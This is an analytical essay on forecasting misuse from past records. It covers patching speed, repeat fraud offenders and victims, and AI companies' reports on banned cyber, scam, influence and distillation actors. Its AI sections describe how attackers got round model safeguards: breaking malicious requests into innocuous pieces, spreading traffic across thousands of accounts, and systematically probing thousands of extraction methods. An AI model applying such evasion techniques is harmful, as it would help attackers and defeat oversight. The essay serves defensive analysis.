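A list of exploited flaws can't protect the first victims. It helps other targets only if attackers take longer to reach them than defenders take to notice the attacks, list the flaw and patch it.

Suppose it takes ten days to detect exploitation and list the flaw, and three more to install the patch. If attackers reach their victims at a steady pace over 100 days, a defender who follows the list avoids 87% of the attacks. If AI lets the attackers finish in 20 days, the defender avoids only 35%, and if they finish in ten, the attacks are over by the time the flaw is listed. In the 20-day case, patching instantly would raise the share avoided only to 50%, because most of the delay comes from detecting and listing the flaw. Cutting that step from ten days to two would raise it to 75%, even with three days for patching.

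Much of the warning time is gone before a typical forecast can help. Martinuz and Ceravolo give counts from which readers can work out when CISA listed the flaws in their study.

| CISA listed the flaw | Published March 17–December 31, 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By day 7 after publication | 70 (53%) | 27 (61%) |
| Days 8–30 | 22 (17%) | 6 (14%) |
| Days 31–210 | 40 (30%) | 11 (25%) |
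| Total | 132 | 44 |

More than half of the flaws that CISA listed within 210 days were on the list by the end of the first week. CISA needs evidence of exploitation before it lists a flaw, so exploitation had already begun by then. Even with the best possible forecast, a monthly patching cycle would have been too slow to fix most of these flaws before attackers exploited them. The share was slightly higher in early 2026, but that figure is based on only 44 flaws, so it is not good evidence of acceleration.

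CISA expects AI to shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes. A patch shows attackers what the vendor changed, and a model that can work backward from the change to the flaw could produce an exploit before many customers have updated. A study that Allodi and colleagues cite found that patching 90% of vulnerable systems could take more than six months.

EPSS handles shorter warning times better than a list does because it can score a flaw on the day it is published. But its model learned from past attacks, made when each new exploit took time and skill to build. If AI removes nearly all of that work, attackers may start using flaws that were not worth the effort before. Empirical Security says that version 3 became only slightly less accurate over two years, but that period ended in early 2025, before the models that now find and exploit flaws by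 themselves. Frequent retraining would help, but the developers can train only on attacks that someone has detected.

Defenders can apply some lessons from the record without predicting the next flaw. Attackers have long favored systems they can reach from the internet and attack automatically, which is why CISA's directive can mark some flaws as urgent before the first known attack. Taking a system off the public internet when it doesn't need to be there protects it from remote attacks through flaws already on the list and flaws that don't have a CVE number yet.

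## Repeat offenders and repeat victims in fraud

Symantec's data could not show which attacks came from the same person. American regulators can usually trace repeated misconduct to the same financial adviser, because professionals registered to sell securities or give investment advice must disclose customer complaints, regulatory actions and criminal cases. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) used these disclosures to follow about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015.

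### Advisers who offend again

The disclosures are in BrokerCheck, a public database run by the industry's self-regulatory body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Egan and colleagues counted six of its 23 disclosure categories as misconduct, including final regulatory actions, criminal cases and customer disputes that ended in a payment. They left out personal bankruptcies and any complaint that was pending, withdrawn or denied. By this definition, 0.60% of advisers had new misconduct in a given year, and 7.28% had at least one case on their record. The median settlement was $40,000, which is a lot to pay over a baseless complaint, though a firm may sometimes settle just to end a dispute.

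Among current financial advisers with a misconduct record, 27% had more than one case. If misconduct were random, with a yearly rate of 0.6%, only about 2% would have had another case in the 3.6 years that the average offender stayed in the data after the first (1 − 0.994^3.6 = 2.1%). Medical malpractice is much closer to random. Its yearly rate is similar, at roughly 1%, but it affects more than half of American physicians at some point, so a past case is weaker evidence about an individual physician.

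The risk of another case falls with time but stays above average for years. An adviser with new misconduct had an 11% chance of another case the following year, about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth, which is still two and a half times the average. Some of the early repeats may be a single dispute that led to filings in two calendar years, but that can hardly explain the higher rate in the ninth year. Advisers with a record had a yearly misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than colleagues in the same firm, county and year, which makes them about five times as likely to offend as the average adviser.

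The true difference in honesty may be smaller, because some registered advisers never deal with clients and have little opportunity to cheat them, and firms probably scrutinize people with a record more closely. Neither problem matters much if the goal is only to predict where the next case will turn up.

Employers react to misconduct. In the following year, 48% of the advisers involved leave their firm, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who leave find another job in the industry within a year, close to the 52% for departing advisers with no recent misconduct. Out of 100 advisers with a new case, 52 keep their job, 21 move to another firm and 27 leave the industry. Those who move tend to join smaller firms that pay almost $15,000 a year less and employ more people with misconduct records. These firms are also less likely to dismiss someone for a new offense.

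The new employers could have looked this up. A good record of past offenders does not prevent repeat offenses if some firms are willing to ignore it, and Egan and colleagues suggest that these firms survive because many of their customers don't know the disclosures exist. FINRA suspended or barred about 700 advisers in 2015, but at a rate of 0.60%, nearly 3,900 advisers would have new misconduct in a typical year.

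### Why the register matters

BrokerCheck keeps an adviser's history together when the adviser changes employers, so researchers can identify repeat offenses across firms. It also lists advisers with no recorded misconduct, so researchers can calculate an average to compare offenders with. Because it shows when advisers leave the industry, researchers don't mistake their departure for reform.

Suppose half of the advisers who offended again in the first year had done so under a new name. The measured reoffense rate would be 5.5% instead of 11%, and the missing cases would look like first offenses by newcomers. Both errors would make known offenders seem less important than they are. More data would not correct these errors, because some repeat offenders in the new cases would also look like newcomers.

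Even this register covers only misconduct that somebody noticed and pursued. An adviser who cheats customers too confused to complain has a clean record.

### Victims who pay again

Research on fraud victims usually relies on what people remember and are willing to admit. The US Postal Inspection Service found a better source when it seized the customer databases of four mail scams. Two of the scams sold fake psychic readings, and two promised lottery or sweepstakes winnings for a fee. In *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention*, Langton, Preble and colleagues (2023) linked the databases, which cover 1.38 million victims and 11.9 million payments between 1999 and 2018.

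About 62% of the victims paid more than once. The 9% who paid more than 20 times lost an average of $1,771 each and supplied 62% of the scammers' revenue, while the 38% who paid once supplied 3%. Individual payments were small, around $24 for a lottery scam and $34 for a psychic scam, so almost all the harm came from repeat payments. A defender who stopped only the second and later payments would have saved most of the money.

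The average gap between payments also shrank, from 201 days between the first and second to 20 days after the twentieth. Individual victims may not have sped up, since the later averages leave out people who paid too rarely to make that many payments. The National Institute of Justice's *Insights Into Mail Fraud Come From Scammers’ Own Records* (2025) notes that the databases record payments, not attempts. Older people paid more often, but they may also have received more letters.

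Later evidence suggests that the pattern lasts. Postal inspectors gave the researchers 2,857 addresses from more recent envelopes they had intercepted on the way to scammers. Exactly 2,000 of those addresses, or 70%, were already in the old databases.

People who have lost money to a scam are more likely to be targeted again, partly because scammers sell the names of those who have paid. Langton and colleagues describe "suckers lists" that mail fraudsters rent, swap and sell to one another. In the terms used for burglary, the sale of a name is a boost, while a victim's loneliness or failing memory is a flag. About 19% of the victims appeared in the databases of at least two of the four scams. A trade in names would produce this overlap, but scammers who each mailed a large share of the country would also reach many of the same people.

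Legitimate companies have supplied such lists too. According to the Justice Department, two employees of Epsilon, a data broker, knowingly sold lists of likely targets to mail fraudsters over ten years, and a court sentenced them to ten and four years in prison. The department told the jury that one fraudster bought nearly 100 lists. Epsilon agreed in 2021 to pay $150 million, most of it to victims. Its algorithms used purchase records to predict who would be a "responsive buyer," so people could end up on a list without having lost money to a scam.

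If past victims are the most likely future victims, warning them should be an efficient defense. Langton and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial of 2,253 households that had recently mailed money to a scammer. They assigned each household to receive nothing, one warning letter, or the letter followed by several more mailings. The table shows how many households the inspectors found paying a scammer again within four months.

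| Household's history | No warning | One letter | Several mailings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also in the old databases | 31.6% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Several recent payments only | 29.2% | 30.6% | 28.0% |
| One known payment | 8.9% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| All households | 28.6% | 26.2% | 23.5% |

A household's history predicted its risk far better than whether it had received a warning. Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) report in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!* that several mailings cut repeat payments by a statistically significant five percentage points (p = 0.029). The smaller effect of a single letter could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from the longest-standing victims. Among households with one known payment, the apparent improvement amounts to two households. The inspectors intercepted only some of the mail, so the true rates are probably higher in every group. The group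 that received several mailings was still getting them for part of the four months, so the effect may fade after the mailings stop.

### Recovery scams

Some frauds work only on people who have already lost money. In a recovery scam, for example, the criminal offers to get the money back for a fee. The earlier loss gives the criminal a pretext and the victim a reason to take the risk.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one such operation, which the company named False Witness and traced, very probably, to Cambodia. The scammers used ChatGPT most often for translation, but also to invent at least six law firms, write their advertisements, and produce fake bar membership cards and attorney registrations. One linked website posed as the FBI's center for reporting internet crime. Victims who made contact moved to a private messaging app, where the "lawyers" claimed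 to work under the supervision of the International Criminal Court and promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all the money. They then asked for a 15% service fee, an activation deposit or a consultation fee, often in cryptocurrency.

These scammers may not have needed a list of past victims, because an advertisement for recovering stolen money attracts people who have had money stolen. A bank or police force that takes a fraud report therefore knows that the victim may be defrauded again, and could warn them about recovery scams in the same conversation.

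### Old scams run with AI

Romance scams are much older than chatbots, and OpenAI divides them, like other scams, into three stages. The "ping" is the first contact, the "zing" stirs up a strong emotion, and the "sting" takes the money. An operation that the company calls Date Bait followed this sequence closely. It advertised a fake dating and escort service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist answered them and sent them to Telegram, a messaging app, where human workers using ChatGPT led them through a series of paid "missions." The scammers then invented one last large fee, which they called "the kill," and blocked the victim once he had paid all he could.

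Someone who knew how romance scams worked in 2015 would have recognized nearly everything except the chatbot. OpenAI thinks each scam's success depended heavily on how the scammers reached victims, in this case through targeted advertising, whatever they used AI for. Its evidence on results is thin. The scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

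In the dating-app network that Anthropic calls GTG-15001, an app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, at least 25,000 people talking to them and about 2.36 million messages. Users had to buy coins to keep chatting. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do, and mixed them into the same feed as the AI personas at a ratio of about one to three.

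Anthropic describes this network as related to a 2025 case, in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. This network was much larger and gave different jobs to different companies' models, but Anthropic found no new technique for misusing a model. Someone forecasting from the 2025 case would have predicted the method correctly but badly underestimated the volume.

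The method was known but still hard to stop. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation showed that the company was charging people under false pretenses. Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time has little evidence of fraud to detect. The clearer signs were in how the whole business ran, with thousands of personas under one operator and software that tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

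### Where fraud suits base rates and where it doesn't

Fraud happens often enough to measure well. Egan and colleagues had about 8 million adviser-years of data, and advisers had new misconduct in 0.60% of them, or roughly 48,000. By contrast, the three terrorism studies behind the 3% return rate recorded 24 returns in total. Feedback on fraud defenses can also be fast. In the postal trial, four months were enough to show whether a warning worked. A defender who guesses wrong can usually absorb the loss and adjust. But the average adviser settlement was about $550,000, nearly 14 times the median, so even for fraud it would be a mistake to count cases without looking at their size.

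This approach works less well when people can easily get new identities. The dating-app studio used many throwaway accounts and bought access through resellers, and an AI company has no equivalent of BrokerCheck to link those accounts. In that situation, records of methods and payment routes are more useful than records of names.

Many offenders have no record to find. Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026) covers 2,402 cases of employee fraud collected by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. In 85% of them the offender had no known history of discipline for fraud, and only 4% involved an earlier fraud conviction. Background checks had raised no concern about 88% of the offenders. That figure leaves out applicants whom employers turned away, so it doesn't show that the checks are useless. Some of the apparent first-time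 offenders have probably committed fraud before. Employers referred only 54% of cases to law enforcement, down from 69% in 2008, and a quiet dismissal leaves little for the next employer to find.

Then there are the people a defender suspects wrongly. Suppose a regulator has a test that catches 90% of the advisers who will offend in the next year and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If b is the base rate, d the share of offenders the test catches and f the share of others it flags, the chance that a flagged adviser will offend is

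P(offender | flag) = b × d / [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

With b at 0.60%, this is 0.0054 / (0.0054 + 0.0497), or about 10%. The test sounds accurate, but nine out of ten flags are wrong because there are 166 other advisers for every offender. The next table applies the test to 100,000 advisers, and then only to those with a record. Egan and colleagues' figures, which the table uses, imply a yearly rate of about 2.8% for advisers with a record and 0.4% for the rest.

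| | Test everyone | Test only those with a record |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers tested | 100,000 | 7,280 |
| Of these, will offend within a year | 600 | 206 |
| Offenders flagged | 540 | 185 |
| Others flagged | 4,970 | 354 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 10% | 34% |
| Offenders missed, tested or not | 60 | 415 |

Testing only people with a record makes each flag more than three times as reliable and prevents about 4,600 false accusations. But it misses two-thirds of the offenders, and nearly all of those it misses have no earlier case. Treating everyone with a record as a suspect without testing them would be worse, because about 97% of them will have no new case that year.

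A second check on the flagged advisers helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it were as accurate as the first, it would raise the share of correct flags from 10% to 66% and still catch 486 of the 600 offenders. In practice, both checks may well flag an honest adviser with unusual clients.

Rarer offenses are much harder to flag accurately. In the earlier example of an AI service with 10 million users, 130 people attempt serious harm in a year. The same test would find 117 of them and wrongly flag about 500,000 others, so only one flag in roughly 4,300 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the test could flag no more than about one innocent user in 85,000.

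The acceptable error rate depends on what happens to the people flagged. A 10% chance of misconduct justifies reviewing an adviser's trades, but not ending the adviser's career. The postal inspectors could accept a far higher error rate. Of the long-standing victims who received no warning, 68% were not caught paying again, but a needless letter costs a stamp and perhaps causes some embarrassment.

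## What AI companies' misuse records show

AI companies have no shared register of offenders like BrokerCheck, so outsiders depend on what each company publishes about the users it bans. The largest public dataset, from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### A year of banned accounts

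The researchers summarized what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of cyberattack techniques grouped under 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data. The accounts had used Claude for 482 techniques across all 14 tactics, which gave 13,873 observations. The average of 16.7 observations per account is close to the median of 16 distinct techniques, so the researchers probably counted each technique at most once per account, whether someone wrote one piece of malware or a hundred.

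| Use of Claude | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defenses, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling security tools | 54.9% |
| Moving through a network after breaking in (lateral movement) | 6.5% |

The accounts used Claude far more to prepare attacks than to carry out their later stages. Some techniques common in real attacks, such as tampering with a victim's cloud systems, were comparatively rare. Attackers may use other tools for that work, so these figures cover only the parts of their attacks that involved Claude.

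The ranking of techniques changed little over the year, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Activity shifted modestly toward work inside networks. Searching a network for valid accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. A defender who had ranked methods by frequency in September 2025 would have had a good forecast of the ranking for the next six months. This is fairly direct evidence that counting past methods helps predict later ones in AI misuse, though it comes from one company, and the data end six months before OpenAI placed Astra at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

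The 832 accounts are not a random sample. Guru and colleagues chose them because Anthropic had enough detail to match their activity to the catalog, and they don't report how many bans they chose from. Suppose Anthropic banned 1,000 malware writers and 1,000 phishers, and had enough detail on 60% of the malware writers but only 10% of the phishers. The sample would contain 600 malware writers and 100 phishers, so malware would appear in 86% of cases instead of half. Selection could also explain some of the stability, because a classifier built to detect malware will keep detecting it.

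The catalog also limits what the count can detect. All 13,873 observations fit an existing category, but the catalog has no category for an AI agent that decides its next step during an attack without asking anyone. A Good-Turing estimate from these data would cover catalog techniques that nobody had yet used Claude for, but not behavior that the catalog leaves out. Many catalog techniques did not appear in the data, including 32 of the 64 listed for evading defenses.

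### A risk score that doesn't forecast attacks

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the actor asked for, and the observed or potential impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. The researchers added them instead so that cases would stay visible when one component was missing or unclear. Their examples are an inexperienced user who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit, and a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim.

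Suppose each component runs from 0 to 10. The accidental exploit might score 0 for threat, 9 for the model's contribution and 6 for impact, while a middling criminal scores 5 on all three. Adding the scores gives 15 in both cases, while multiplying them gives 0 for the accident and 125 for the criminal. Adding makes sense for deciding which cases an investigator should read first, since the accident shows that the model will produce something dangerous. It makes less sense for estimating the harm that will follow.

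Guru and colleagues say that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also doesn't estimate the chance that a banned user will return. To turn the score into a forecast, Anthropic would have to learn how often accounts with a given score went on to harm someone, and AI companies often can't see what happens outside their own services. CISA can more easily compile its list of exploited flaws, because an attack on a flaw leaves evidence on the victim's systems.

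The share of accounts with a score of medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, although the accounts' techniques hardly changed. A moderate shift in scores can move many accounts across a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, a rise of about six points in the average would be enough to produce this increase. The researchers attribute the increase partly to less skilled actors using Claude inside victims' networks, and they accept that better detection may have contributed. They also say that the number of actors is growing, but these percentages can't establish that because they describe only the accounts selected for analysis.

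The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, so technique count explains only about 7% of the variation in scores. The Chinese spying campaign GTG-1002 received the maximum score, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used just as many techniques. Technique count also varied little with skill. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

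Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference probably comes from the scoring itself, which gives more weight to techniques that the researchers consider more harmful. Filtering for lateral movement would also miss most of the accounts that scored medium or higher. At least a third of the 832 accounts, or about 280, scored that high, so the 54 could be at most a fifth of them.

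### Actors who come back

Guru and colleagues do not report how many of the 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic had banned before. The evidence on returning actors comes from individual cases.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported the return of Stop News, a Russian influence operation that it had disrupted and described a year earlier. The new accounts wrote for the same fake news outlets in Africa and Britain, and the operators still seemed to work for a marketing company that ran propaganda alongside ordinary advertising. The original operation had produced an unusual number of images, but the new one mostly produced text, including scripts for short news videos. The operators apparently made the videos with other companies' models. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign interference, had noticed that AI-generated images became much rarer after OpenAI and Meta published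 reports on the operation.

A detector built around the images would have done little against the second operation. The websites, audience and message would have been much better clues, because the operation could not have changed them without giving up its purpose or the outlets it had already built. Publishing a case can make part of the record out of date. In the same report, OpenAI describes a scam network that asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, after months of public discussion about dashes as a sign of AI writing.

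The operation achieved little after its return. By August 2025 its main X account had 172 followers, and its most successful post had four retweets. OpenAI's 2024 assessment of the operation's reach had relied largely on apparent partnerships with British websites, which later research found were probably fictional. An analyst who used that assessment to estimate the harm from a return would have started with too high an estimate.

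Some actors seem to use more than one company's models. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation called A2Z in 2024, and the actor behind it later turned out to have links to an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI credits Anthropic's public report with making the connection possible. The actor may have switched to Claude because of OpenAI's ban or may have used both companies' models from the beginning. Either is plausible, since OpenAI had reported in February 2025 that some Chinese actors seemed to have used, or tried to use, both its models and another American company's.

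Anthropic reported that Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable model but gave up when the safeguards spoiled its results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to Opus 4.6, a less protected Claude model, and to another American company's leading model, because they thought their safeguards were weaker. An analyst with only Fable's records would have seen the attempts stop but not the switch to other models.

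Anthropic says that the Chinese technology company Alibaba ran the largest distillation campaign it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool that it already had ready. The ban probably caused Alibaba some expense and trouble, but it did not end the campaign.

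Smaller operators can also return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a platform that gave life-science researchers covert access to Claude, and its operator regained access within days. Close monitoring should therefore start immediately after a ban, because a review a few months later would be too late to catch actors like these as they return.

### Why an account is not an actor

The examples in this table show how far the number of accounts can differ from the number of people or organizations behind them.

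| Case | Accounts | Who was behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news in Bangladesh | 29 | One person |
| Alibaba's first pool | Nearly 5,000 | One company |
| A network relaying Moonshot's traffic | 5,380 | One company, forwarding its customers' requests |
| A reseller's relay | 1 | More than a dozen unrelated customers |
| A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 | 15,000 | Unknown |

The first four cases come from Anthropic. Moonshot is a Chinese AI company that, according to Anthropic, secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and saved at least some of the answers to train its models. Over ten days, it sent almost 300,000 requests through the 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Many ordinary customers use Claude more than that, so a limit on each account's activity would not have exposed the network.

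The fifth case had even less activity per account. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI noticed 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users over two days in late July, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users reached 15,000 within days. OpenAI attributed a core group to people working for Moonshot but did not publish its evidence. It said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, so the record could contain one attempt or many.

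Investigators can find such networks by looking for patterns in prompts, payment details, connections and timing across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Resellers make this harder because they put unrelated people behind the same account or network. Some sell access in countries where the AI company doesn't offer its service, and many of their customers may only want help with ordinary work. The Tech Outlook's *DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax accused of extracting Claude’s capabilities* describes a network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An investigator who finds malware in a reseller's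 account and treats the account as one actor will attribute the other customers' activity to the malware writer. Banning the whole network stops more misuse, but it also cuts off everyone else using it.

Stolen keys cause a different error. One extortionist Anthropic investigated spent about three weeks attacking other organizations with a key stolen from a victim. In Anthropic's logs, it would have looked as if an established customer had started committing crimes. If nobody discovered the theft, the customer would go on the list of known actors instead of the thief.

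Account totals can therefore rise or fall without any change in the number of actors. OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week in its campaign against distillation, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). Bans rose sharply over the summer of 2026. That could mean more companies were trying to copy OpenAI's models, the same few had opened more accounts, or OpenAI had become better at detecting such accounts.

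The same problem affects the 832-account dataset, since Guru and colleagues use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably. It has little effect on the shares of common techniques. If 100 of the 560 accounts that wrote malware belonged to one gang, counting the gang once would lower malware's share only from 67% to 63%. The shares of rare techniques can change proportionally more. If one gang held 20 of the 54 accounts that used lateral movement, counting it once would lower that technique's share from 6.5% to 4.3%, and lateral movement, the supposed marker of a dangerous actor, might mostly describe that gang.

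### Familiar methods with less human work

In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the actors it had banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. For example, Chinese-speaking hackers whose targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and fix their tools. OpenAI found no new tactics in its cyber cases and no sign that its models had given attackers new offensive capabilities. It said the models had consistently refused openly malicious requests, so the actors asked for pieces of code that looked harmless on their own.

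Eleven months later, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about methods. None of the cyber operations in its September 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing. Anthropic had picked these cases because they were unusually notable and novel, so the absence of new techniques is stronger evidence that they are rare than it would be in a typical sample. Investigators may still have missed attacks that didn't resemble anything they knew.

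AI was doing considerably more of the work. In most of the 2026 cyber cases, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One attacker went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A French-speaking hacktivist working alone targeted 42 organizations and breached at least 14.

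When attacks take less effort, an attacker can also reuse a success immediately. The extortionist GTG-50020, who had broken into an AI vendor's testing system, led a further campaign against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The attacker found one approach that worked and tried it on all of them with small adjustments. A forecast based on the first of these attacks would have been right about both the method and the kind of target, but the other companies would have had only days to act on it.

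As with roadside bombs, whether an attack counts as new depends on how closely the analyst looks. The hacktivist broke into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular program for running websites. A group in China's Hunan province used AI agents to search security products and network equipment for flaws, and one automated search found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. Exploiting software flaws is an old method, so these cases support Anthropic's conclusion, but a defender who only patches known flaws is still exposed to attacks like these.

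Influence operations also combine AI with older tactics. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to help run a fake research center in Latin America, but that much of what the center published seems to have been original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for. Recruiting people under a false flag is much older than chatbots. A classifier for AI-written propaganda would probably have missed much of the center's output.

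Distillation is the clearest case of misuse that could not have had a long record, because it needs a valuable AI model to copy. Even so, further attempts became predictable soon after the first few. OpenAI began investigating distillation in January 2025. By February 2026, Google had disrupted a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to extract its Gemini model's reasoning, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic has since attributed campaigns to seven Chinese developers.

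The specific method was harder to predict. OpenAI described the method in its July 2026 case as novel, but Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek used much the same method against Claude in campaigns it observed between May and July. A method that is new to one company may therefore already be in another's records, and a shared record would let companies learn of it sooner than if each had to discover it alone. OpenAI did share what it had learned with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

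Attackers can also search for new methods systematically. One developer sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method for extracting its reasoning. Nearly all failed, and the developer built a larger campaign on the few that worked. These requests violate the assumptions behind the Good-Turing estimate. Counting them would make new methods look common and ineffective just before a few became the main threat.

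### The missing return rate

The main threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI describe individual cases of banned actors returning, but they don't give the share who return. They also don't give a full count of attempts, including those that a model refused or a classifier blocked. Anthropic's published total of banned accounts can't replace these figures because it counts accounts rather than people.

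The published cases don't support a reliable estimate of how often disrupted actors return. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks. It labeled two influence operations "recidivist," Stop News and, in its June 2025 report, STORM-2035. Two out of 40 is 5%, which happens to match the upper end of the usual range of recidivism rates for convicted terrorists. But OpenAI chose which cases to publish, had disrupted some of them only weeks earlier, and could count only the returns it recognized. This rate would also leave out an actor who reappeared at another company, as the A2Z actor did.

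OpenAI says that large scam centers "very often" respond to disruption by trying to restart, with some changes to avoid detection. This suggests a much higher figure, though "very often" could mean 40% or 90%. These centers are also organized businesses with staff to pay, so they have more reason to return than an amateur does.

Even an honest company would find its own return rate hard to interpret. Suppose it bans 100 actors and 40 of them continue to misuse AI, 15 through new accounts with the same company and 25 elsewhere. If the company recognizes nine of the 15, it would report a return rate of 9%. If it recognized all 15, the reported rate would rise to 15% and its bans would seem less effective. It would have to compare records with other companies to discover that 40% had continued.

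A company could estimate how many returning actors it misses by comparing two ways of finding them, a technique biologists use to count animals. Suppose its classifiers identify 30 returning actors, tips from outside researchers identify 20, and 12 are on both lists. The classifiers found 12 of the 20 actors in the tips, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all returning actors, there are 30/0.6 = 50 in total. The two lists contain 38 different actors, so about 12 remain undiscovered. This assumes the lists are independent. If careless actors are more likely to appear on both, as seems probable, the true number of undiscovered actors is higher.

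Without figures on how many banned actors return, a company has to plan for a wide range. If it bans 200 serious actors a year, a return rate of 5% means ten returns and 50% means 100. A few investigators might handle ten by hand, but 100 would justify building automated tools to recognize returning actors.

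## Threats with little or no record

Companies could learn how often banned actors return by tracking more of them. But they can't measure the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic from past cases, because no terrorist is known to have started an epidemic, with or without AI. Novelty-focused threat modeling is meant for threats like this. The analyst starts with a harm that a model might make possible and works out which safeguards would prevent it.

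### From an imagined harm to a safeguard

The analyst first chooses an actor and a harm, such as a science graduate with little lab experience who wants to start an epidemic. The analyst then lists the steps that person would have to take and identifies which ones a model makes easier than the internet and textbooks already do. Testers measure the model's ability on those steps, for example by comparing people who use it with people who don't. The company then sets a capability threshold, which is a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards.

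Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes a similar procedure. Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines a "critical capability level" as the minimum set of abilities the model would need. It also sets an alert threshold to warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches this threshold, Google analyzes it more closely and prepares a response plan.

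Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also set thresholds for biological weapons. The table simplifies the wording. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so its thresholds may change.

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Lets a well-funded team develop new weapons without the rare specialists it would otherwise need |
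| Google | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | Helps the same actors enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI | Helps novices create known threats | Helps experts create highly dangerous new threats, or does the work without them |

At the lower threshold, Anthropic uses classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the model. At the higher threshold, it applies protections at least as strong to a wider range of requests. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the higher threshold to match the threat more closely.

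Uplift depends on what a company compares its model with. Google sets its thresholds relative to a world without generative AI, and Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. If a company compared each model only with its latest competitors, every release might look like a small step, even if a few years of releases greatly increased what attackers could do. Google does consider competitors' models when it decides whether a release is acceptable, since withholding one model does little good if an equally capable one is available with weaker safeguards.

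Capability thresholds let a company prepare before it has any record of misuse. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, when its models were well below the abilities the framework described. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September 2026, it already had a policy that required stronger safeguards. These precautions can be expensive. OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computation, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

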